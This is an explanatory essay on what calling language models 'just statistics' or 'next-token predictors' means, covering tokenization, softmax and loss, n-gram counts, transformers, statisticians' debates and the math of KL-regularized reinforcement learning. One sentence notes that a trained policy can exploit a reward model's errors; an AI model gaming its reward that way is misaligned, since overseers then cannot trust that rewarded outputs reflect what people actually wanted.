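# What "just statistics" means in debates about language models

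## How language models work and why they are called statistical

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. People often call these models "just statistics", but they rarely specify whether they mean that a model repeats word frequencies, was fitted to data, outputs probabilities, or has no access to meaning. Sorting out these claims requires some understanding of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer and where the word "statistical" came from.

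### Tokens and sampling

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Where it splits the text depends more on which sequences of characters are common than on which are meaningful. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*).

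The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The program can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or take the most probable token every time. It can also use a setting called temperature to make unlikely choices rarer or more frequent. The model itself outputs only the probabilities, so the same model can yield quite different texts from the same prompt.

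### One prediction worked through

The network computes a score for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

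| Candidate | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability | Loss if this token is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| second token | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| third token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The last column shows the loss used in training, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right next token. The right token is known because the training text already exists. The loss is about 0.41 if the first token is right (its unrounded probability is 0.665) and 2.41 if the third token is right. The average of this loss over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss.

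Training reduces the model's prediction error by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Calculus gives the direction of each change. If the model assigns three possible tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the first token is correct, its score should rise in proportion to 0.33, the difference between 0.67 and 1. The other two scores should fall in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09. The training program traces these corrections back through the network, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats the process on more text.

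The average loss cannot fall below a minimum that depends on how unpredictable the text is, and a model reaches that minimum only if its probabilities match the true ones. In this respect the goal of training is statistical. But a model can arrive at its probabilities in more than one way, and the loss does not specify which.

### Counting words, and where it fails

The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often it followed the previous few words in some collection of text. A bigram model uses only one previous word. The counts below come from a larger table in Jurafsky and Martin, based on 9,332 sentences put to the Berkeley Restaurant Project, an early dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. Each cell shows how often the word at the top followed the word on the left.

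| | want | to | eat | chinese | food | All occurrences of the word on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **i** | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2,533 |
| **want** | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 927 |
| **to** | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 | 2,417 |
| **eat** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 746 |
| **chinese** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 158 |

Training such a model means counting word pairs and dividing. "Want" followed "i" 827 times out of 2,533, which gives a probability of 0.33, and "food" followed "chinese" 82 times out of 158, which gives 0.52. Multiplying these probabilities across a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is 0.000031 for "I want English food". Even this small table reflects some grammar, since a verb usually follows "to", and some of what people in Berkeley liked to eat.

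Most of the larger table consists of zeros. Some zeros mark sequences that hardly anyone would say, while others appear only because the sample is small. For example, "food" never follows "to" in these sentences, though "I prefer wine to food" is ordinary English. The counts don't distinguish the two cases, so the model gives both a probability of zero. Because the model multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of a sentence, one zero gives the entire sentence a probability of zero.

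Engineers dealt with this by smoothing, which takes some probability away from sequences that occurred and spreads it over those that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count. This moves too much probability, because so many possible sequences never occurred. The probability of "to" after "want", for example, drops from 0.66 to 0.26. Better methods use the counts of shorter sequences when the longer ones have none. But smoothing over individual words doesn't let a model use the similarities between them. If the text contains "a hard decision" and never "a difficult decision", the count for the first phrase doesn't help the model estimate the probability of the second.

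Longer sequences improve predictions up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin fitted three models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on other articles from the paper. Perplexity is, roughly, the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next. It was 962 for a model that used no previous word, 170 for one previous word and 109 for two. But as sequences get longer, the number of possible ones soon far exceeds the number in any collection of text. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and punctuation marks, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million different pairs and about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of four. Jurafsky and Martin's four-word model of Shakespeare generated the sentence "It cannot be but so", which appears in *King John*. Only six continuations follow "It cannot be" in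 the plays, so the model could do little but copy.

### What a transformer does instead

The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, returns the same kind of output as an n-gram model but computes it differently. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. In outline, it has four steps. The sizes are for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and come from the lecture notes *Transformers*.

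1. The network replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 12,288 numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Training sets these numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.
2. An operation called attention combines information across the context. For each position the network computes how much weight every earlier position should carry, and mixes in information from their vectors accordingly. At the word "it", for instance, much of the weight may fall on the noun that "it" stands for, which differs from sentence to sentence.
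3. A smaller network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and this smaller network make up one layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers, each working on the output of the one before.
4. From the final vector at the last position, the network computes a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The network never looks up how often one word followed another, and a table of such counts would be too large for all but very short contexts. With GPT-3's vocabulary, a table for sequences of only three tokens would need about 127 trillion cells, and GPT-3 accepts contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. Nearly every context of that length is new, but the network can still compute scores for it. Because "hard" and "difficult" have similar vectors, training on a phrase that contains one of them partly carries over to the same phrase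 with the other.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result of training as an approximation to the conditional distribution of language given context, "not a table of canned completions". That distribution is still statistical, a vast set of probabilities for what follows what. The model approximates it through a long computation whose details were learned in training, not written by engineers. Millière and Buckner point out that a transformer can also store passages of its training text and reproduce them word for word. The design alone therefore does not guarantee that a model does more than copy, and experiments are needed to determine how far a given model does.

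### From base model to deployed system

Training on existing text, usually called pretraining, produces a base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A base model continues its prompt, which does not always mean answering it. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", and the output was another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation, since exercises often come in lists.

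Developers correct this with instruction tuning. They collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model further on them. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it covers only the response tokens.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates whole responses, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. The reward may come from a person or another model judging which of two responses is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. After this stage, the probabilities no longer simply estimate how existing text would continue, so "prediction" is a less obvious name for what the model does. Lin stresses that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter on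 top.

People use a language model as part of a deployed system. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, but the company that offers it adds standing instructions, a sampling method, safety filters, often some form of memory, and tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a command as text, a surrounding program carries it out and puts the result into the context, and the model continues from there. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model was asked what else, besides the Apple Remote, could control the program that Apple had designed the remote for. Its first search returned the program's name, Front Row. A search for that name failed, but a more specific one succeeded, and the model answered that the function keys of a keyboard could control it. The model generated every command one token at a time, but the facts came from pages that the search returned, so a description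 of the base model alone would omit the source of the answer.

### How the label travelled

Statistical work on text is older than computers. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and calculated how the probability of a vowel depended on the one or two letters before it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated written English as the output of a stochastic process, which chooses each symbol with probabilities that may depend on earlier symbols. He built samples of artificial English from the frequencies of letters, then of letter pairs and triples, then of words and word pairs. The word-pair sample includes the words "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon was studying how to transmit messages efficiently, and he set aside their meaning as "irrelevant to the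 engineering problem".

In 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time (later versions of the game use words). The subject got 89 of 129 right, or 69%. In a further test, with 100 preceding letters known, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100; the best possible guesser with only one preceding letter would get about 29. Shannon's explanation was that every speaker implicitly has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", including familiarity with idioms, clichés and grammar. So in 1951 "statistics" could already mean either frequencies in a table or whatever lets a competent reader anticipate a text.

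The mathematician Warren Weaver, influenced by Shannon's theory, proposed in a 1949 memorandum that computers could translate by statistical techniques. Little came of the proposal for some time. The linguist Noam Chomsky's objections to statistical models of grammar helped turn the field towards hand-written rules, which dominated from about 1965 to the early 1990s. The revival of statistical methods began in speech recognition, where Fred Jelinek's group at IBM developed n-gram models and coined the term "language model" between 1975 and 1985. By the late 1980s the group's methods were spreading to written text. In statistical machine translation, an n-gram model helped select the more probable wording among candidate translations.

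In those years, a "statistical" system learned its behaviour from data, while a symbolic one followed rules that linguists had written. Neural language models, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s, were statistical in this sense. So was the transformer, which first succeeded at the old task of translation. Vaswani and colleagues used it to beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard automatic score. The term "statistical" remained in use because the contrast with written rules still held.

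Teaching materials still present n-gram models and large language models as related. Jurafsky and Martin's slides, *Introduction to Large Language Models*, note that both assign probabilities to sequences of words and generate text by sampling. They differ in training, since n-gram models are trained on counts and large language models learn to guess the next word. A current model is therefore statistical in the 1980s sense of the word. But the word also suggests a table of counts, with its zeros for unseen sequences and its line copied from *King John*, and a transformer does not work that way. The dispute over "just statistics" is about how much this difference matters, and whether the known limits of count tables also apply to current models.

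## Five meanings of "statistics" and "statistical"

People who call a language model statistical can mean at least five different things. The table names each meaning and lists what it excludes. The last column matters most in an argument, because a description that fits every computer program cannot show that language models in particular lack something.

| Sense | What makes something statistical | True of a language model? | What it excludes |
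|---|---|---|---|
| counting | it summarises how often things occurred in the data | depends on what the model learned | anything that goes beyond recorded frequencies |
| estimation | someone fitted it to data so that it would generalise to unseen cases | yes | rules written entirely by hand |
| association | the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to define it | depends on which variables are meant | claims about causes |
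| probability | it gives probabilities or draws outputs at random | yes | programs that return one fixed answer |
| calculation | it works by arithmetic on numbers | yes | no computer program |

### Counts, fitted constants and chance

Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* checks the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against letter frequencies from a trillion words of English. IE is almost four times as common as EI, so "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to 75%, because words such as "science" and "society" make CIE nearly three times as common as CEI. These numbers are statistical in the counting sense. They show how often the rule holds but do not explain English spelling, which in Norvig's view would take a model of phonemes, syllables and the languages that words came from.

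The n-gram models of the 1980s were statistical in this sense too. A transformer contains no table of counts, but training could have given it parameters that reproduce much the same frequencies. Researchers can test this by measuring how closely a model's predictions follow n-gram counts.

Norvig, a computer scientist who spent about 14 years on logical rules for language before he turned to probabilities, uses "statistical" in the estimation sense, to mean any mathematical model trained on data. His example is Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two masses as *F* = *G**m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>. Physicists estimate the constant *G* from experiments that contain random error, so the law counts as a statistical model even though it does not summarize frequencies. The law has one fitted constant, which is too few to store its data. A large language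 model has billions and might store some of its data, which is a reason to test whether it copies.

Newton's law also shows how the estimation sense differs from the probability sense. It was fitted to data, but it gives a force, not a probability distribution. Conversely, a model of a fair die can assign a probability of one sixth to each face without using any data. A language model is statistical in both senses. But Norvig points out that every deterministic model is also a probabilistic one, with probabilities that are all 0 or 1. A model therefore loses no abilities by giving its answers as probabilities. Random output is even weaker evidence that a model lacks abilities, because the randomness comes from sampling and not from the model.

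The calculation sense often appears in friendly explanations. *Large Language Models are Just Statistics* (2025), a blog post for people who analyse data, stresses that computers work with numbers and that matrix multiplication "features heavily" in language models. Both statements are true, and the first also applies to a grammar checker built from hand-written rules.

More specifically, the post identifies the network's last step as multinomial logistic regression. In this standard method, an analyst describes each case by a list of numbers, multiplies them by fitted weights to get a score for each possible category, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. A language model does the same with tokens as its categories, so the comparison is accurate for this step. But in a language model the earlier layers compute the numbers that describe each case, instead of an analyst choosing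 them, and we can't infer from the name of the last step what those layers have computed.

### Association, and between which variables

The association sense comes from research on causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls a concept associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, meaning the probability of every combination of their values. Correlation, regression and conditional independence are associational, while effect, influence and confounding are causal. For example, a doctor cannot work out from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing a symptom would cure the disease.

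Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, work through a case with aspirin. Let *Z* be how severe a headache is at first, *T* the dose a person takes and *Y* how long the headache lasts. Apart from random noise, they assume that

*T* = *Z*<sup>*a*</sup> and *Y* = *Z*<sup>*b*</sup>/*T*<sup>*c*</sup>.

With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2.68 and *c* = 1, people who take more aspirin have longer headaches on average, because people take more for worse headaches. If someone else assigned the doses regardless of severity, doubling the dose would halve the expected duration, so the association between dose and duration has the opposite sign to the effect of dose on duration.

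Pearl has said that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman finds it baffling that Pearl wraps statistical problems in a causal structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the word "statistical", which they think people use too narrowly, to mean only associations among observed variables. They write one joint distribution for people who choose their own aspirin dose and people who are assigned one, and they assume that aspirin acts on the body in the same way in both groups. Ordinary probability theory then gives the effect of an assigned dose. Neither side believes that data alone would have been enough, but they disagree about whether an analysis that adds such an assumption still counts as statistics.

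For a base model, the observed variables are tokens. Pretraining teaches the model to estimate the probability of the next token given the context, which is associational by Pearl's definition. But the training text includes reports of drug trials and explanations of how aspirin works, so a model limited to associations among tokens is not necessarily limited to associations between doses and headaches. How much it can learn about causes from such text is a separate question.

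### A table and an adder

An example from addition shows how much the estimation and probability senses leave unspecified. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose an engineer picks 8,000 of them at random and trains two models on their sums. One model stores the pairs and their sums in a table. The other learns to add the units, carry if necessary and add the tens.

Both models answer all 8,000 training pairs correctly. The table has no entry for the other 2,000, so its best guess from its counts is the most common sum, 99, which 100 of the 10,000 pairs produce (from 0 + 99 to 99 + 0). That guess is right about 1% of the time.

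| | Right on the 8,000 training pairs | Right on the 2,000 new pairs | Right on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 8,000 | about 20 | about 8,020 |
| adder | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The engineer fitted both models to the same data, so both are statistical in the estimation sense. Both can also output probabilities. For a new pair, the table can give each sum a probability in proportion to how often it occurred in training, with a little smoothing for sums that never occurred. Its average loss on new pairs is then about 5.1, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 165 equally likely sums. The adder can put nearly all its probability on the right answer, which brings its loss close to zero. But both can reach a loss of zero on the training pairs, so the training loss does not distinguish them. Only the counting sense of "statistical" distinguishes them, since it fits the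 table and not the adder.

Norvig makes a related point with handshakes. If every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other, nine justices make 36 handshakes. A table for zero to nine justices and the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 both give this number, and they agree everywhere in that range. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no entry. Similarly, a table of all 10,000 sums would match the adder on every pair in the range, so a test would need larger numbers to tell them apart. This is why people who test language models try to use questions that were not in the training text.

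Success on new questions still doesn't prove that a model has learned the general rule. A third model might estimate 37 + 45 by averaging two stored neighbours, 37 + 44 = 81 and 37 + 46 = 83. It would get most of the 2,000 new pairs right without being able to add, but it would fail on 640 + 275, which has no stored neighbours. Researchers would have to test numbers well outside the training range or examine what the model computes internally to tell it from the adder. A language model could also work like the table when it recites famous quotations and like the adder when it does some arithmetic, so a result for one task may not apply to another.

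### An argument that changes its meaning midway

Many uses of "just statistics" rest on an argument of this form:

1. Language models are statistical.
2. Statistics cannot capture structure.
3. Therefore language models cannot capture structure.

Such an argument works only if "statistical" means the same thing in both premises. But the word tends to have the estimation sense in the first premise, which makes that premise obviously true, and the counting sense in the second, which makes that one at least plausible.

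| Meaning of "statistical" | First premise | Second premise | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimation in both | true | false | yes, but from a false premise |
| counting in both | unproven | true of some structure | only for that structure, and only if experiments confirm the first premise |
| estimation, then counting | true | true of some structure | no |

The second premise is false in the estimation sense because people have fitted structured models to data. Unlike the imaginary adder, probabilistic context-free grammars are a real example. Their rules build phrases inside other phrases, and each rule has a probability that researchers can estimate from text.

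In the counting sense, the second premise is right about some kinds of structure. Chomsky's objection to statistical grammar in 1957 included sentences like "She never, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment". The verb must be "fiddles" after "she" and "fiddle" after "I", however often "ever" occurs. An n-gram model, a kind of Markov chain, can't match the verb to its subject once "ever" is repeated enough times. Norvig accepts this criticism of Markov chains but objects that Chomsky extended it to probabilistic models in general, even though probabilistic grammars with nested phrases don't have this defect.

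Even simple counts capture more than Chomsky expected. He made up the grammatical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which had never occurred before. He argued that a statistical model could not tell it from the same words in reverse order. Norvig trained a crude model with smoothing on books published between 1800 and 1954, before the sentence existed. The model assigned the grammatical version about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

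Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, find the same shift in current linguistics and call it the String Statistics Strawman. The shift also occurs in writing for general readers. *No Mathematical Theory*, a Cybernetic Forests essay critical of the AI industry, begins by calling a language model a statistical model that discovers patterns in text, including rules of grammar. Later, it says the model measures "word frequency and association" and attributes accuracy to repetition. Its reason is that people know koalas are mammals and write so more often than they write that koalas are serpents, so a model could produce the right sentence without understanding anything about koalas. This shows that frequencies would be enough for that sentence, but not that the model relies on them. A sentence that common is also a poor test, because a table of word frequencies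 and a model with some knowledge of animals would both get it right.

A critic can repair the argument by adding a premise, for example that a model trained only on text learns nothing except frequencies. The argument is then valid, but its conclusion depends on the new premise, which needs its own evidence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes the opposite position, that co-occurrence is merely the regularity a model can learn most easily. According to the paper, statistical learning may under the right conditions also reach abstractions that depend on meaning, so the two need not conflict.

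Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models distinguish what is true in principle from what is true "only statistically". Tigers are striped because they are tigers, whereas cars have radios only in the sense that most of them do. People are very sensitive to this distinction, and some researchers have argued that nobody could learn it from experience. All the models responded to how common a property was. When the researchers controlled for that, earlier models struggled to separate the two kinds of statement, and GPT-4 succeeded. The counting sense of "statistical" would lead one to expect the earlier failures but not GPT-4's success. The estimation sense applies to all of these models, since developers fitted every one to data, so it could not have predicted which would fail.

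### How statisticians use the word

Statisticians disagree about what counts as a statistical model. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and distinguished two cultures by how they treat the inside of the box. Data modellers assume a form for it, such as a straight line plus random noise, estimate the parameters from data and interpret them as facts about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outputs well on cases held back from training. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and placed neural networks in the algorithmic culture with the remaining 2%.

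Breiman sided with the 2%. He described a study of whether a university paid women less, in which a statistician fitted a linear regression to salaries with gender and 25 other variables. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the study had focused on the model instead of the problem. Conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and they can be wrong about the world if the model is a poor match for it.

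For contrast, Breiman described a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to examine it. The data were mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. Breiman fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to data on 25,000 compounds. It correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. When he explained the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

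A language model is an algorithmic model, like the chlorine tree. Its developers did not start by assuming a process that generates English, and people can't interpret its parameters one by one. A strict data modeller could therefore deny that it is a statistical model. Norvig suspects that this is also what bothers Chomsky, who complained in 2011 that researchers now count "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. The complaint is reasonable if the aim is to explain language to people. But Breiman's division is about what modellers assume and want to find out, not what the fitted function computes. For example, a network trained on sums might memorise a table of answers or learn to add, and the person who trained it could be an algorithmic modeller in either case.

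In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, the statistician Weijie Su (2025) argues that language models are "inherently statistical models" because they depend so heavily on data (the estimation sense) and generate text at random (the probability sense). He does not conclude that they can only repeat frequencies, and he notes research in which transformers learned entire algorithms for statistical problems. His main concern is what statistics could contribute to language models. He grants that they are by design purely predictive, in the tradition of Breiman's 2%, but thinks they need the other culture's methods for quantifying uncertainty. One example is watermarking, in which a developer slightly biases the random choice of tokens so that a statistical test can later identify the text as machine-written.

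In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman recommended Su's paper and asked why some machine learning researchers dismissed such methods. She linked to a recent post by the computer scientist Ben Recht, *Standard error of what now* (2025), which attacked the checklist that authors must complete for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021 the checklist had a single line on error bars. By 2024 it asked authors to state, among other things, whether the bars showed the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. Recht called statistics "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval".

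In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht (2025) argues that statistical tests serve mainly as regulations, which people agree on before they collect data. A regulator might agree to approve a drug if the correlation between receiving it and recovering is at least *t*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is an agreed threshold. With 400 patients and the conventional *t* of 1.96, the correlation has to reach 0.098. Recht thinks such rules are valuable because they are transparent and bind everyone in advance. He sees no similar benefit for machine learning, where anyone can run published code and judge the result.

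Statistics in Recht's sense is something institutions do, so it cannot be a property of a language model. In his reply to Hullman, *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he accepts that machine learning is "statistical prediction" and denies only that classical inferential statistics, with its significance tests and error bars, has anything interesting to add. He and Su therefore agree that language models are statistical in the estimation sense.

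Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, thought both had overstated reasonable positions. He argued that language models cannot "need" new statistical foundations because they already exist and work, though he expects them to benefit from new statistical ideas. He also argued that a bad checklist does not make statistics a set of arbitrary rules. An anonymous commenter objected that statistics had contributed almost nothing to modern language models, which had succeeded even though statistical theory implied that models with so many parameters should fail. Gelman called this a misunderstanding, because statisticians had been studying models with many parameters for decades.

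Su replied that by "need" he had meant a condition for trustworthy use. He argued that because a model's outputs vary at random, no deterministic check can establish how reliable it is, so users have to rely on statistical guarantees. That holds for any system whose answers vary at random, however it produces them. An adder that gave a random wrong sum once in a thousand answers would need the same kind of testing as the table.

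## What "prediction" means before and after reinforcement learning

People who call a language model "just statistics" often add that it only predicts the next word. "Prediction" is as ambiguous as "statistical", and the ambiguity matters more now that developers train models first on existing text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses.

### Four uses of the word

| Use of "prediction" | Example | What could prove it wrong |
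|---|---|---|
| forecast of an event | "It will rain tomorrow" | tomorrow's weather |
| guess at a withheld token | in pretraining, a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.3 after "The cat" | the next word of the training text |
| output distribution | a model gives every token a probability after a user's new question | no single token |
| choice for reward | a model writes "Suppose" because answers that began that way earned more reward | nothing, though a low reward would suggest a poor choice |

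A guess in pretraining resembles a forecast because the right answer exists independently of the model, in the training text. Machine learning researchers also use "prediction" more loosely, for any output of a fitted model. They say an image classifier "predicts" a cat when it labels a photograph, although the cat is already in the picture.

A newly generated token is a prediction only in a loose sense, because there is no existing text to check it against. Suppose a user asks for a poem, and the model gives "moon" a probability of 0.3 and "sea" 0.2 as the next word. If the program draws "sea", that becomes the next word of the poem.

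What a model writes can still be false. If it writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the sentence is false because the capital is Canberra, not because the model mispredicted the next word. In pretraining, "Sydney" would be the correct prediction if the training text contained the same mistake.

One could still read each output as a forecast of how the text would continue if it came from the training collection. That reading suits a base model, and researchers can test it on held-out text, but it fits much less well after reinforcement learning. In the blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Boris the Brave accepts the word "prediction" for pretraining but argues that it no longer fits afterwards. Reinforcement learning scores the whole response, so there is no correct next token to compare with the model's output.

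### Two chess systems

In a short commentary, Stephen Downes (2026) describes Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess systems. One names the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move with the highest probability of winning, and learned partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second system a next-move predictor, and Downes finds the argument convincing.

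Suppose that in some position grandmasters exchange queens 70% of the time and sacrifice a rook 2% of the time, but the sacrifice wins more often. The system that imitates grandmasters predicts the exchange, and it is wrong if the grandmaster plays something else. The system that plays to win picks the sacrifice, and nobody could show that this was a mistake by checking what grandmasters play. This system may still rely on prediction, since it estimates each move's chance of winning, but it is predicting the result of the game.

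Lin gives a real example, Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its Go match against Lee Sedol. It had seemed extremely unlikely that a professional would play such a move, but it was highly effective, and professionals later adopted it. AlphaGo was not a language model, and it searched through possible continuations before it moved.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study both kinds of training in one network. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters to continue human games from the website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens. They then trained the models to write out possible lines of play before moving. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for finding every move in a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The models output probabilities for the same 81 tokens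 at every stage, so the form of the output doesn't show whether a model gives higher probability to the moves people usually play or to the moves that solve the puzzle.

### What reward does to the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each action is a choice of the next token. When no program can check the answers, developers use a reward model, a second network trained to estimate which responses people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors more easily than those of a fixed check.

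*LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) breaks a common objective for training on human preferences into three terms: the reward for the whole response, a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities, and some ordinary next-token training on the original text. Dalvi concedes that the last term is literally next-token prediction and that the penalty is arguably a proxy for it, so only the reward term is different in kind.

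The reward and the penalty together have an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain what such training does. Let π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives to a response *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. (In practice the starting point is often a model that has already had instruction tuning.) Training maximises

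average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of ln(π(*y*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)),

where both averages are over responses from the model in training. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving.

At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This requires *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) to have the same value for every response. Solving for π(*y*) gives

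π(*y*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks.

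For example, suppose the base model gives a right answer a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.25. The right answer gets a weight of 0.1 × *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 5.46, and the wrong one keeps its weight of 0.9. Dividing 5.46 by the total of 6.36 gives the right answer a new probability of about 0.86. The table compares this with other probabilities the model could give the right answer.

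| Probability of the right answer | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A model that always gave the right answer would get more reward, but the penalty would increase by more than the reward. The probability of the right answer that maximizes reward minus the penalty is 0.23 when β is 1 and above 0.999 when β is 0.1.

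The formula for whole responses also fixes the probability of each token. A token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the average of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> over the base model's possible continuations from that token. For example, a solution might begin with "Clearly", which has a probability of 0.8 and leads to a right answer 5% of the time, or with "Suppose", which has a probability of 0.2 and leads to a right answer half the time. With β at 0.25, the probability of "Suppose" rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. Neither word is right or wrong as an opening. "Suppose" becomes more likely because right answers follow it more often, and this is the precise sense in which a trained policy picks a token because it leads to reward.

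If β is zero, the formula no longer applies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then contains no reference to the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would suit a chess program but not a model asked for stories, which would write the same one every time.

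### The reply that reward only reweights text

A critic can argue that reinforcement learning only reweights a text predictor, because the formula multiplies the base model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues make a technical version of this case. They treat the base model as a prior, meaning the probabilities held before seeing new evidence, and the reward as the evidence that updates it. They argue that training for reward without the penalty damages a model's fluency and variety, and that related methods that are not reinforcement learning work about as well. They conclude that calling the process reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". But their argument applies only to training with the penalty, which developers sometimes leave out.

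A reader commenting on Boris the Brave's post writes that critics know reinforcement learning exists, but that many weaknesses of language models, such as having skills that depend heavily on what the training data covered, still seem to come from next-token training.

Taken literally, the claim that training "only reweights" responses rules out almost nothing. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model gives every possible text some probability. Even a model that chose uniformly among GPT-3's 50,257 tokens would give any particular 100-token proof a probability of about 10<sup>−470</sup>. If training turned that model into a mathematician, the training would still only have reweighted texts that were already possible. The claim is informative only if it limits how unlikely a response can be and still count as something the base model could do.

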